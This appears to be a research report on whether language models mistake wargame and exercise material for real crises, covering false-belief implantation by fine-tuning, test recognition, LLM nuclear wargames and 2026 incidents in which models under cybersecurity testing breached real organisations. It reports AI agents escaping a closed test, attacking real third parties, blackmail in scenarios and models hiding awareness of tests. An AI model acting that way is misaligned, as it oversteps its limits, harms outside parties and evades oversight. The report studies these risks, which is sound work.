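The example overstates the reliability of exercise marks because it assumes that they never appear on real data. Suppose that an indication of a real attack has one chance in a thousand of receiving an exercise mark by mistake. Only about one in ten million marked indications would then be real. Nobody would investigate marked indications, and an officer who saw one would have good reason to continue the exercise. Even if the second sensor confirmed a marked indication, the chance that it was real would be only about one in 10,000.

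A real attack wrongly marked as an exercise is very hard to catch by looking at the warning. Engineers can protect against this error better earlier in the chain, by letting only the equipment that generates simulated data attach an exercise mark, and never the equipment that handles sensor reports. This design would make it much harder for a real missile to arrive labelled as an exercise, though it would not have helped the officer in Hawaii, who faced a contradictory recording.

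## Can a language model trained on wargames take their content for fact?

Marking text as an exercise helps only readers who see the mark, and a language model may be trained on text that has lost it. If a developer fine-tunes a model on military documents that include wargame scripts and records, the model might treat an invented attack as a real one when later asked for advice.

A language model trained on wargames could plausibly take their content for fact. In experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, and the models then answered as if the content were true, sometimes even when every document began with a warning that it was false. But the researchers designed those documents to implant a claim, and none of them were wargames.

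These researchers call the result a "belief", meaning only that the model consistently answers and acts as if a claim were true. The word has the same meaning here.

### What training rewards

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make this sum as small as possible over all the training text:

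sum of −log p(next word | preceding words)

A wargame might include the invented sentence "A missile sank the frigate Halden." If the model gives "Halden" a probability of 2%, that word adds about 3.9 to the training loss, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 90%, it adds only about 0.1. The improvement is the same whether the ship sank in a war, a novel or an exercise, because the loss is calculated only from the probabilities the model gives to the words.

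Truth can still matter indirectly, because a true statement usually fits a great deal of other text, and learning it helps the model predict that text too. The model can also learn to predict different text when a passage begins with "exercise". It therefore separates scenarios from reports only to the extent that the surrounding text distinguishes them.

Developers cut long documents into passages before training. If a twelve-page scenario has "exercise" only on its first page and is cut into one passage per page, eleven passages lack the mark, and the loss of the *Halden* looks the same in them as it would in a real ship's log. Longer passages would help because more of the text would share a passage with the mark. Marking the top of every page would also help, unless the software that prepares the text deletes repeated headers as clutter.

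### How invented facts take hold

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply a model can absorb false claims. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, a method Anthropic researchers had described earlier that year. In this method, an AI system writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all take a false claim for granted, and researchers then fine-tune a model on them.

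In the main experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 invented documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One set of documents gave the usual oven temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Its answers usually followed the false claim, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

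Challenging the model did little to change its beliefs. When researchers told it that its training had just included something false and asked for its real opinion, its belief in the false claim fell only slightly. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions, and the trained model often tried to persuade its opponent. More time to reason did not help either. Another model, Qwen3-32B, changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

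On 11 September 2001, Powell could find out whether a reported hijacking was real by asking the caller. Asking a language model is less useful if its training has taught it to take wargame content for fact.

The kind of claim made a large difference. The last column of this table is an inference, since the experiments did not involve wargames:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result | Closest match in a wargame |
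|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged | An impossible weapon |
| Plausible technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenge | A wrong range for a real missile |
| Event before the model's training data ends | A golfer rejected a move to a new league in 2022 | Mostly withstood challenge | An altered version of a past crisis |
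| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly withstood challenge | A crisis set in the near future |

The most plausible false claims were also the hardest to detect from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier on that activity in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate true statements from implanted false ones. It identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

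A wargame designer who wants players to take a scenario seriously will try to make it plausible, so its events would be among the claims models absorb most easily. However, the results for later events partly reflect how the researchers chose those events. They took surprising news and claimed it had not happened, which the model already found likely before training.

The amount of text required is a reason to worry less. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 500 tokens a page, a twelve-page scenario holds 6,000 tokens, so it would take about 170 scenarios describing the same events to reach even one million. On this evidence, a single stray script should not make a model treat the sinking of the *Halden* as fact.

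A large exercise could come closer to making a model believe an invented attack was real if many headquarters wrote orders, logs and news bulletins about it. When Slocum and colleagues varied the documents more without adding to their number, the model used the false claim more widely in its reasoning, while paraphrases of one text mainly affected its answers to direct questions. Repeated training on a smaller set also worked for the more plausible claims.

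A fine-tuned model may also bring up its new material where it does not belong. One model trained on a false story about a drug's approval for a nerve disease mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. A model advising people with the same fault could cite an invented attack when discussing a real one. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and putting a short tag before each invented document both reduced the problem, but the final models still mentioned the invented claims somewhat too often.

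### Training text labelled as false

The obvious remedy is to mark all twelve passages instead of just one. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by putting a notice at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified which parts were false, and another version attributed the document to "Makebelievistan".

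These notices weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims. Yet when the researchers showed the models the documents and asked about them, the models easily recognized the documents as false. So a developer cannot assume that a model that can read an exercise mark will learn nothing from the marked text.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with a list of false claims and an instruction to act as if they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction was less effective on ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers, though they did not establish this.

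If that explanation is right, how a wargame record is written could matter more than whether it is labelled as an exercise. A transcript that tells the model to play a staff officer in an invented war might do less harm than a situation report headed "exercise". Nobody appears to have tested this.

Another experiment suggests that marks can work under gentler training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model accept any claim placed in a special field at the start of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many invented facts, putting each document's fact in the field before it. The model's belief rate on simple questions about facts it had never seen rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

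The more useful result for wargames came from choosing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest rate tested, the model accepted the false facts when they were in the field, but without the field it believed them no more than the untrained model did. At the two higher rates, the false facts also affected its answers without the field.

The difference between the two experiments may be partly because a mark that reveals what comes next leaves less for the weights to learn. During training, the push to raise a correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the field has just stated that the *Halden* sank, p might be 0.9, so 1 − p is 0.1. If the only warning is "exercise", p might be 0.02, so 1 − p is 0.98.

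That cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarized the false claims and still failed to protect the model. The amount of training differed too. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for one claim, while Sutradhar and Roger kept about 500 for each fact in their main model.

Naming a document's source may help less than hoped. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models may learn during training to give more weight to documents that look trustworthy. But Slocum and colleagues found no strong effect when they rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

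Source labels in the prompt seem to affect which statements a model favors. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting statements from different kinds of source. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating a statement from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Favoring official sources could mislead an adviser, because an exercise script may come from a real military headquarters and look as official as a real report.

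### Why models keep Harry Potter apart from history

A model can learn a great deal of fiction without taking it for fact. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B whether various people and things were real or fictional, and measured the probability that it would answer "real". Before any extra training, that probability was 1% for Harry Potter and 3% for the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in the film *Blade Runner*.

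Fiction can make a model better at handling factual text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two small language models that differed only in their training text. Training on fiction improved predictions of words such as "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles. Removing every invented story from the training data could therefore make such predictions worse.

A language model has more chances to learn that famous fiction is invented than that a wargame is. Reviews, encyclopaedias and fans describe Harry Potter as a character in a novel, so many texts outside the books identify him as fictional. Few texts outside the exercise would mention the *Halden*, and perhaps none would say the ship was invented. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes fictional claims that a model has probably encountered from invented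 claims that are new to it. As its title indicates, familiarity is associated with more stable beliefs.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing separation between fact and fiction. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents about the habits of AI systems, such as a concern for animal welfare. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the model then gave him a 55% chance of being real, and the Tyrell Corporation 53%. On average, the gap in probability between real names and newly made-up ones shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The researchers call this reality drift.

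A check of the model's internal activity also found a smaller gap, but this time mainly because the model's confidence in real things had fallen. Either change would be bad in an adviser, which could treat an invented military unit as real or a real one as doubtful.

The same training made the model less consistent when it chose between two items. Its consistency score fell from 65 to 33, on a scale where 0 means tossing a coin and 100 means always making the same choice. If every pair were alike, the model would have gone from choosing its preferred item about five times in six to about two times in three. An adviser with this fault might recommend different actions when an officer asked the same question twice.

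Nutter and colleagues found that the damage depended on the method. Putting a short tag before every training document reduced the average credit given to known fiction from 52% to 26%, and to made-up names from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach.

The timing of the training mattered even more. Developers normally train a raw text predictor first and then train it further to be an assistant. When the researchers added the invented documents before the assistant training, the model rated unrelated made-up names only five points more likely to be real than a comparison model did. But it still gave the invented things named in the documents a 94% to 95% chance of being real. Adding wargames at this point might therefore preserve a model's general ability to recognize fiction while still teaching it that the *Halden* sank.

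### False events and false assumptions

A model could learn a mistaken idea of how crises unfold, such as expecting an incident at sea to lead to missile strikes within days, even if it doesn't believe that the *Halden* sank or that any of the ships existed.

An officer can look up whether a frigate sank, though the model may make this harder by citing invented support for its claim. One of the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained cited a nonexistent authority for a false fact and described the true account as outdated. A false assumption is harder to catch because there is no single record to check it against. It may appear only as a slight bias across many recommendations that each look reasonable.

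Wargames are probably a biased sample of crises. Players get little practice if the first warning turns out to be a computer fault and the game ends there, so designers have a reason to continue the crisis until someone must decide whether to use force. This claim rests on designers' incentives, not on evidence from particular games.

The planners of Carter's 1977 rehearsal picked a slower kind of attack to leave time for discussion. A model that learned warning times from scripts like this one would overestimate how long a president has to respond, even though every script correctly described its own scenario.

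The following example uses invented numbers to show how a bias can enter through training. Suppose 1,000 training passages describe what followed a missile warning. Exercises supply 900 of them, and in nine out of ten of these the warning is a genuine attack within the scenario. The other 100 come from history, and all are false alarms. The probability that minimises the training sum is the share of attacks among the passages that the model cannot tell apart:

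| Exercise passages that carry a mark | Unmarked passages | Attacks among them | Chance of attack the model learns for an unmarked warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 810 | 81% |
| 1 in 12 | 925 | About 743 | 80% |
| 11 in 12 | 175 | About 68 | 39% |
| All | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Marking only the first page of each scenario has almost no effect. Even when eleven pages in twelve carry the mark, the model learns that an unmarked warning has a 39% chance of being an attack, although the historical passages contain no attacks. The table's figures also depend on the model keeping marked and unmarked text completely apart, and the experiments with false documents give reason to doubt that it does.

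Real models see far more varied text and would not learn such a simple rule. But there is evidence that they absorb an outlook as well as particular facts. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened on more distant topics but still affected results on a task measuring gender bias.

Training a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. Nutter and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 15% of a set of harmless questions on other subjects. With risky financial advice, the figure was 17%. Both training sets consisted of conversations in which the assistant gave bad advice, so they resemble a record of a player ordering a strike more than a description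 of one.

Later training can weaken such effects. Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about how an AI system should behave. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to blackmail someone, its developers had measured a blackmail rate of 0% before it became an assistant, compared with 19% for a model trained without those documents. After later training, the rates were 32.5% with the documents and 45% without them. Assumptions from wargames might similarly fade if the developer added the wargames early in training, but some of their influence could remain.

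### What a direct test would require

A brief search found no study that trained a model on wargame records and then tested its advice on a crisis presented as real. Researchers have placed models in simulated crises, but those experiments test how a model responds to its prompt and don't show what it would learn from wargame training.

In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) describe the closest candidate, a system for military planning whose models they claim to have trained on 2,847 complete wargame transcripts. The tests they list include ratings by 47 senior strategists, 127 historical decisions and 89 wargame scenarios. None of the test descriptions mentions checking whether the models confuse exercise events with real ones.

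There are also reasons to doubt that the system exists as described. The developers reported the results themselves. The number 2,847 is the count given for both the wargame transcripts and the historical campaign plans used in fine-tuning. The larger model supposedly processed more than two trillion tokens from a training set of two billion, which would mean going through the same text about a thousand times.

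Imanov and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the model's output departs from established military doctrine. The penalty encourages agreement with doctrine but does not test whether a claim is true. If the doctrine contains a mistaken assumption about an opponent, the penalty would train the model to adopt it.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model, the first on unmarked wargame records, the second on the same records with a mark in every passage, and the third on an equal amount of ordinary military text. They would then give all three the same new crisis, presented as real. If a model's answers cited the loss of the *Halden*, it would have learned a false event as fact. If its answers recommended force more often than the third copy's without citing any invented event, that would suggest it had learned a false assumption.

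Researchers could test assumptions more cleanly by borrowing a design from Anthropic, which created one set of invented documents in which its model Claude often cheats to get a high score and another in which Claude never does. The documents discuss cheating but contain no examples of it. A version for wargames could describe one world in which crises usually end in strikes and another in which they usually end in talks, without including any game records. Any difference between the models trained on the two sets would come from the descriptions of how crises end.

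Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing 40,000 such documents for one claim costs about $80, not counting training. Detailed records of real wargames could be harder to obtain, since governments may classify them.

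## Can a language model tell from its prompt whether a crisis is real?

A language model that has never trained on a wargame can still receive one in its prompt and may mistake the invented attack for a real one. It can also mistake reports of a real attack for a test. Both errors are possible because a model judges a crisis by the text it receives, and exercise writers try to make their text resemble real reports.

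No national warning system is known to use a language model, so the closest evidence comes from military planning tools, experiments on whether models recognise tests, and simulated nuclear crises.

### Planning and wargaming in one system

The clearest American example of a shared system is Thunderforge, a programme of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In March 2025 the unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract. It planned to combine language models, simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming" to help the military prepare for and carry out operations (DefenseScoop, 2025). An agent here is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, often using other software. The system was to be "a unified planning ecosystem where AI agents simulate wargaming and planning scenarios", according to the contract announcement quoted by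 MeriTalk. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to get it first.

Two months later, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command would use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. By October 2026 both commands were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news item that repeats reporting from Breaking Defense. The item also says that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster in an independent test, but it does not name the tester. The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook that the news item describes. The 36% figure and the extent of the deployment are therefore best treated as the company's claims.

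A smaller company, Danti, sells AI agents that compare imagery, sensor data and news reports and help staff write briefings. ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform* reports that US Special Operations Command brought the platform into Trojan Footprint 26, an exercise in Europe, where planners used it on commercial satellite images, maritime information and news feeds. Danti says that nearly all the combatant commands now use it. If so, staff may ask the same tool about an invented enemy during an exercise and a real one a week later.

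None of this shows that exercise material has ever leaked into real planning. But these tools may soon produce far more simulated material than human exercise staff ever did. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post by two Scale AI authors, says that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan. If each run produced a one-page summary, one night would produce thousands of pages about battles that never happened. The post doesn't explain how commands would keep those pages separate from live reports, though a promotional post would be unlikely to cover that.

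### What reaches the model

A language model's answer depends on its weights, its prompt and some randomness in choosing words. If a real crisis and an exercise produce the same prompt, the model has the same chance of giving any particular answer in both. A more capable model has the same problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

Exercise prompts usually differ a little from real ones. They might use an invented country, a future date or a suspiciously tidy sequence of events. Suppose that 80% of exercise prompts contain a clue that never appears in a real prompt, and the other 20% are indistinguishable from real ones. A model that noticed every clue would still have to guess about prompts without one. If it called all of those real, it would be right about every real crisis and wrong about 20% of exercises. More realistic scenarios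 would contain fewer of these clues, so the model would mistake more exercises for real crises.

Some AI systems accept images, and an agent can query a database or a sensor, but the results still reach the model as data supplied by other software. Tadross and Jonker describe an alerting system in which a crude sensor that picks up an anomaly immediately tasks a better one to investigate. This improves on a single report and resembles the independent confirmation that NORAD relied on. During an exercise, however, the software that supplies the second sensor's readings might supply simulated ones, as the satellite ground station in Australia did by mistake in March 1980. The model would then have two reports that agree and no way to tell that they came from the same simulation.

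### How an exercise script gets into an answer

A document store gives exercise text an easy way into a prompt. In a common design, the software cuts every document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its subject matter. When an officer asks a question, the software turns that into numbers too, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and copies those passages into the prompt. A usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

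similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow whose coordinates are the entries of a. The most similar passages score close to 1.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and no single one has a simple meaning. A toy version with three numbers can still show the problem. Let them measure how much a passage concerns missile strikes, ships and exercises. An officer asks, "Has a missile hit any of our ships?", which becomes (1, 1, 0). The store contains the invented frigate *Halden* from the earlier example, with and without its exercise mark:

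| Passage | Numbers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "A missile sank the frigate *Halden*." | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| "Exercise: a missile sank the frigate *Halden*." | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| "All ships reported in this morning. No damage." | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.83 |

The true answer is in the third passage, the live report, which ranks last. Even the marked exercise passage ranks above it, because the search looks for text about missiles hitting ships and the live report says that nothing happened. If the software copies only the top two passages, the model never receives the live report.

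A small amount of exercise material can dominate the answers to the questions that matter most. In a store of 100,000 passages, for example, 1,000 might come from exercises, while most of the others concern fuel, weather, repairs and personnel. Missiles rarely hit ships in peacetime, so perhaps five live passages would describe a missile hitting a ship, compared with 200 from exercises. Exercises would then make up 1% of the store but about 98% of the passages on this subject. An officer who tested the system with everyday questions would almost never see an exercise passage, and might conclude that the store contained none.

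The model's own summary can make matters worse. It may say "one frigate lost" and leave out the word "exercise", even if the original passage contained it. If someone files that summary in the same document store, the next search returns two documents about the loss, and the newer one looks like a staff assessment. The second document could then seem to confirm the first, much as sirens and a television caption made one officer's mistake look like several warnings in Hawaii in 2018.

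### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. Researchers worry about it mainly because a model that recognises a safety test might behave differently in the test than in use. Their experiments also give some idea of how well models can tell artificial situations from real ones.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests of AI systems and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked up to five closed questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from normal service. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

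The main result is each model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each family of closed models, the newest one scored highest, so later models may well do better.

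Even an AUROC of 0.89 would be a poor basis for deciding whether an attack is real. An adviser needs a threshold score above which it treats a record as a test. Since dismissing a real attack could be disastrous, suppose its designers set the threshold so that it rarely does so. The next table shows how many tests the model would then catch. It assumes that the scores of tests and of real records follow bell curves of equal width, which simplifies the experiment considerably. The last row is hypothetical.

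| AUROC | Tests caught if 5% of real records are called tests | Tests caught if 1% of real records are called tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.89 | 54% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

On these assumptions, even the best model in the experiment would classify nearly three quarters of tests as real if its threshold were set to dismiss only one real record in a hundred. A threshold that caught more tests would also dismiss more real events.

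Li and colleagues also found that a model's judgment of whether a conversation is a test depends partly on which AI took part in it. They collected real conversations involving six AI models and had each model rate how test-like all of them were. Every model rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, with an average score of 0.41, while those with GPT and Gemini models averaged 0.53 and 0.60. Further analysis pointed to writing style as the main cause. A military headquarters that changed the software that drafts its reports might therefore also change how real those reports seem to a model, even if the facts in them stayed the same.

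The wording of the question also mattered. For two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the task, but did so about nine times in ten when asked where the same records came from. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this works well for some models and badly for others. An officer who asks a model "Is this real?" may get a different answer if the question is reworded.

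The experiment asked every model outright, so Li and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They add that this limit may not hold if a model hid what it recognised, and nobody has ruled that out.

Models do sometimes raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues recall an early case in which Claude 3 Opus, searching a long text, suggested that the passage it found had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention." The suspicion was correct. But a planted passage stands out if it is unrelated to the text around it, whereas a report on the *Halden* would blend in with the other naval reports in a folder.

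### When a real crisis looks like a test

Models vary widely in how often they mention such suspicions. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of some runs. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. Anthropic found that the share rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from tests, where the suspicion was correct, so they don't show how often a model would wrongly raise it in a real emergency.

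A language model might mistake a real crisis for an exercise or fiction. The real records in *EvalDetectBench* were mostly coding sessions and ordinary chats, and none of the listed sources specialises in emergencies. If a model learned what real use looks like from such material, a nuclear crisis would be very unusual by comparison. Most detailed accounts of missiles landing on American cities are fiction or exercises, so a true report would resemble invented text more than anything in the historical record.

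Several of the questions Li and colleagues used show what kind of clue might mislead a model. One is whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally, with informal phrasing and spontaneous replies, or looks planned. But a genuine warning message is formal, follows a template and contains no small talk. Another is whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer looks like, which would be true of almost any staff officer who wants a briefing in the standard format. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions for a similar reason. It assumed that real requests always come from a person, so it gave wrong results for messages from automated systems, which include missile warnings.

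A model's training text ends on some date, so its only information about later events comes from its prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that a model may tend to disbelieve surprising news from after that date. This is reasonable because most surprising things don't happen, but it means a model might keep doubting reports of a real surprise attack after a human reader had seen enough to be convinced.

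A model with such doubts might still answer, but write "in this scenario" in an otherwise sensible assessment, or discuss the options as if nobody would act on them. An officer in a hurry could overlook the phrase. The officer would also need to know whether the model had noticed something wrong with the reports or had merely found the situation improbable, and that would be hard to tell.

### Nuclear wargames with models

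Several researchers have given language models a simulated crisis and recorded how the models acted. The largest recent set of results comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

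The states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

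At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The percentages for each model count the 14 times it played a side, including both sides of its game against itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
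| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of moving that action one to three steps further up the list. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, and the rule turned them into an attack on cities. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text explains that it did not.)

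The accident rule also created a smaller version of this section's problem. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. Its opponent saw the same record entry as for a deliberate attack and could only guess at the intent.

No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest action any of them took, returning to the positions held before the crisis, made up about 7% of all choices.

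Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won three quarters of its games. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. That seems right, but the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because the games that had them also had different stories. In one, defeat meant the destruction of the regime. In another, the prompt included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

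These results fit two earlier studies from 2024 that Payne summarises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Newer trials have gone beyond models playing each other. Wargaming Weekly, in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*, lists one that put an AI adversary into a NATO wargame about an Arctic crisis.

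### What the games say about real advice

Payne's rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats of strategic nuclear attack also counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon. A model had access to the results of earlier turns, so it could have learned that restraint was losing. An adviser to a real government would have more to protect than a score, including the people in the cities.

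The 30 actions also didn't include checking whether the reports were true. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt included a statement that intelligence agencies had high confidence in an imminent attack, and the model had no one it could contact. On 9 November 1979, officers who saw an apparent attack compared it with data straight from the sensors. Payne's games show how models act when they have to accept that a crisis is happening, but not whether a model would have doubted the 1979 display, as an adviser would have needed to do that morning.

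The models' explanations also read as though they were written for a scripted game. Claude justified one aggressive move by saying that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". GPT-5.2 defended a nuclear strike as a way to "force a halt before Turn 20", when the game was due to end, although a real crisis has no scheduled end. These remarks don't prove that the models would have acted differently if they had classified the war as real, but they make it hard to treat the choices as evidence of what the models would recommend to a president.

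Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting had primed the models to imitate history. He points out that the models behaved very differently from each other in the same setting and kept their distinctive styles when they switched sides. This answers that criticism well, but it doesn't show whether the models took the crisis to be real, since three people can play the same board game differently while all knowing it is a game.

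If the models did know the crises were simulated, their advice in a real one could be more aggressive or more cautious than the wargames suggest. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that a simulation has no consequences. Payne's results don't show which is true, and he ran too few games to estimate even the basic rates precisely. A model deliberately chose all-out war once in 21 games, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%.

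A better experiment would give the model the same reports with a heading that calls them an exercise, a heading that calls them real, or no heading. Researchers would count how often the model recommends force and how often it asks for confirmation first. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in recommendations of force from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 runs for each version. That would take little computing if each run is a single written assessment, but much more if each is a 40-turn game.

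The heading that calls the reports real would be false, and a model might suspect this. Researchers can partly get around the problem by using models whose internal workings are open to them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test and thereby changed how the model behaved. Altering the same activity while a model reads the version headed "real" would show whether hidden suspicion had been affecting its advice. Only the developers could run this experiment on closed models such as the three that Payne tested.

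## What happened when tests of AI systems were connected to real networks in 2026?

People can wrongly tell a language model that it is in a simulation. This happened in 2026 during security tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The models had to attack invented companies on a closed network, but the test machines had a working internet connection, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, built or ran the test environment in every case. (The July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face was different, because OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a closed test.)

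### How the tests reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases that occurred during capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompt also set no limit on where the models could search.

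In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic checks removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems after losing contact with its assigned target.

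The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about its own agents. It searched the records of 141,006 runs and found all three cases by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026). Later in September Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as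 serious.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN quoted by Willison (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular said the cause was the same as in Anthropic's cases, according to ComplexDiscovery.

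Google's tests took place in May. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had kept quiet because the model, a version of Gemini, had done no damage. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited the researchers.

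| Company | When the tests ran | How the breaches came to light | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own search of transcripts | Up to about seven months |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google | May | Irregular told Google | About two months |

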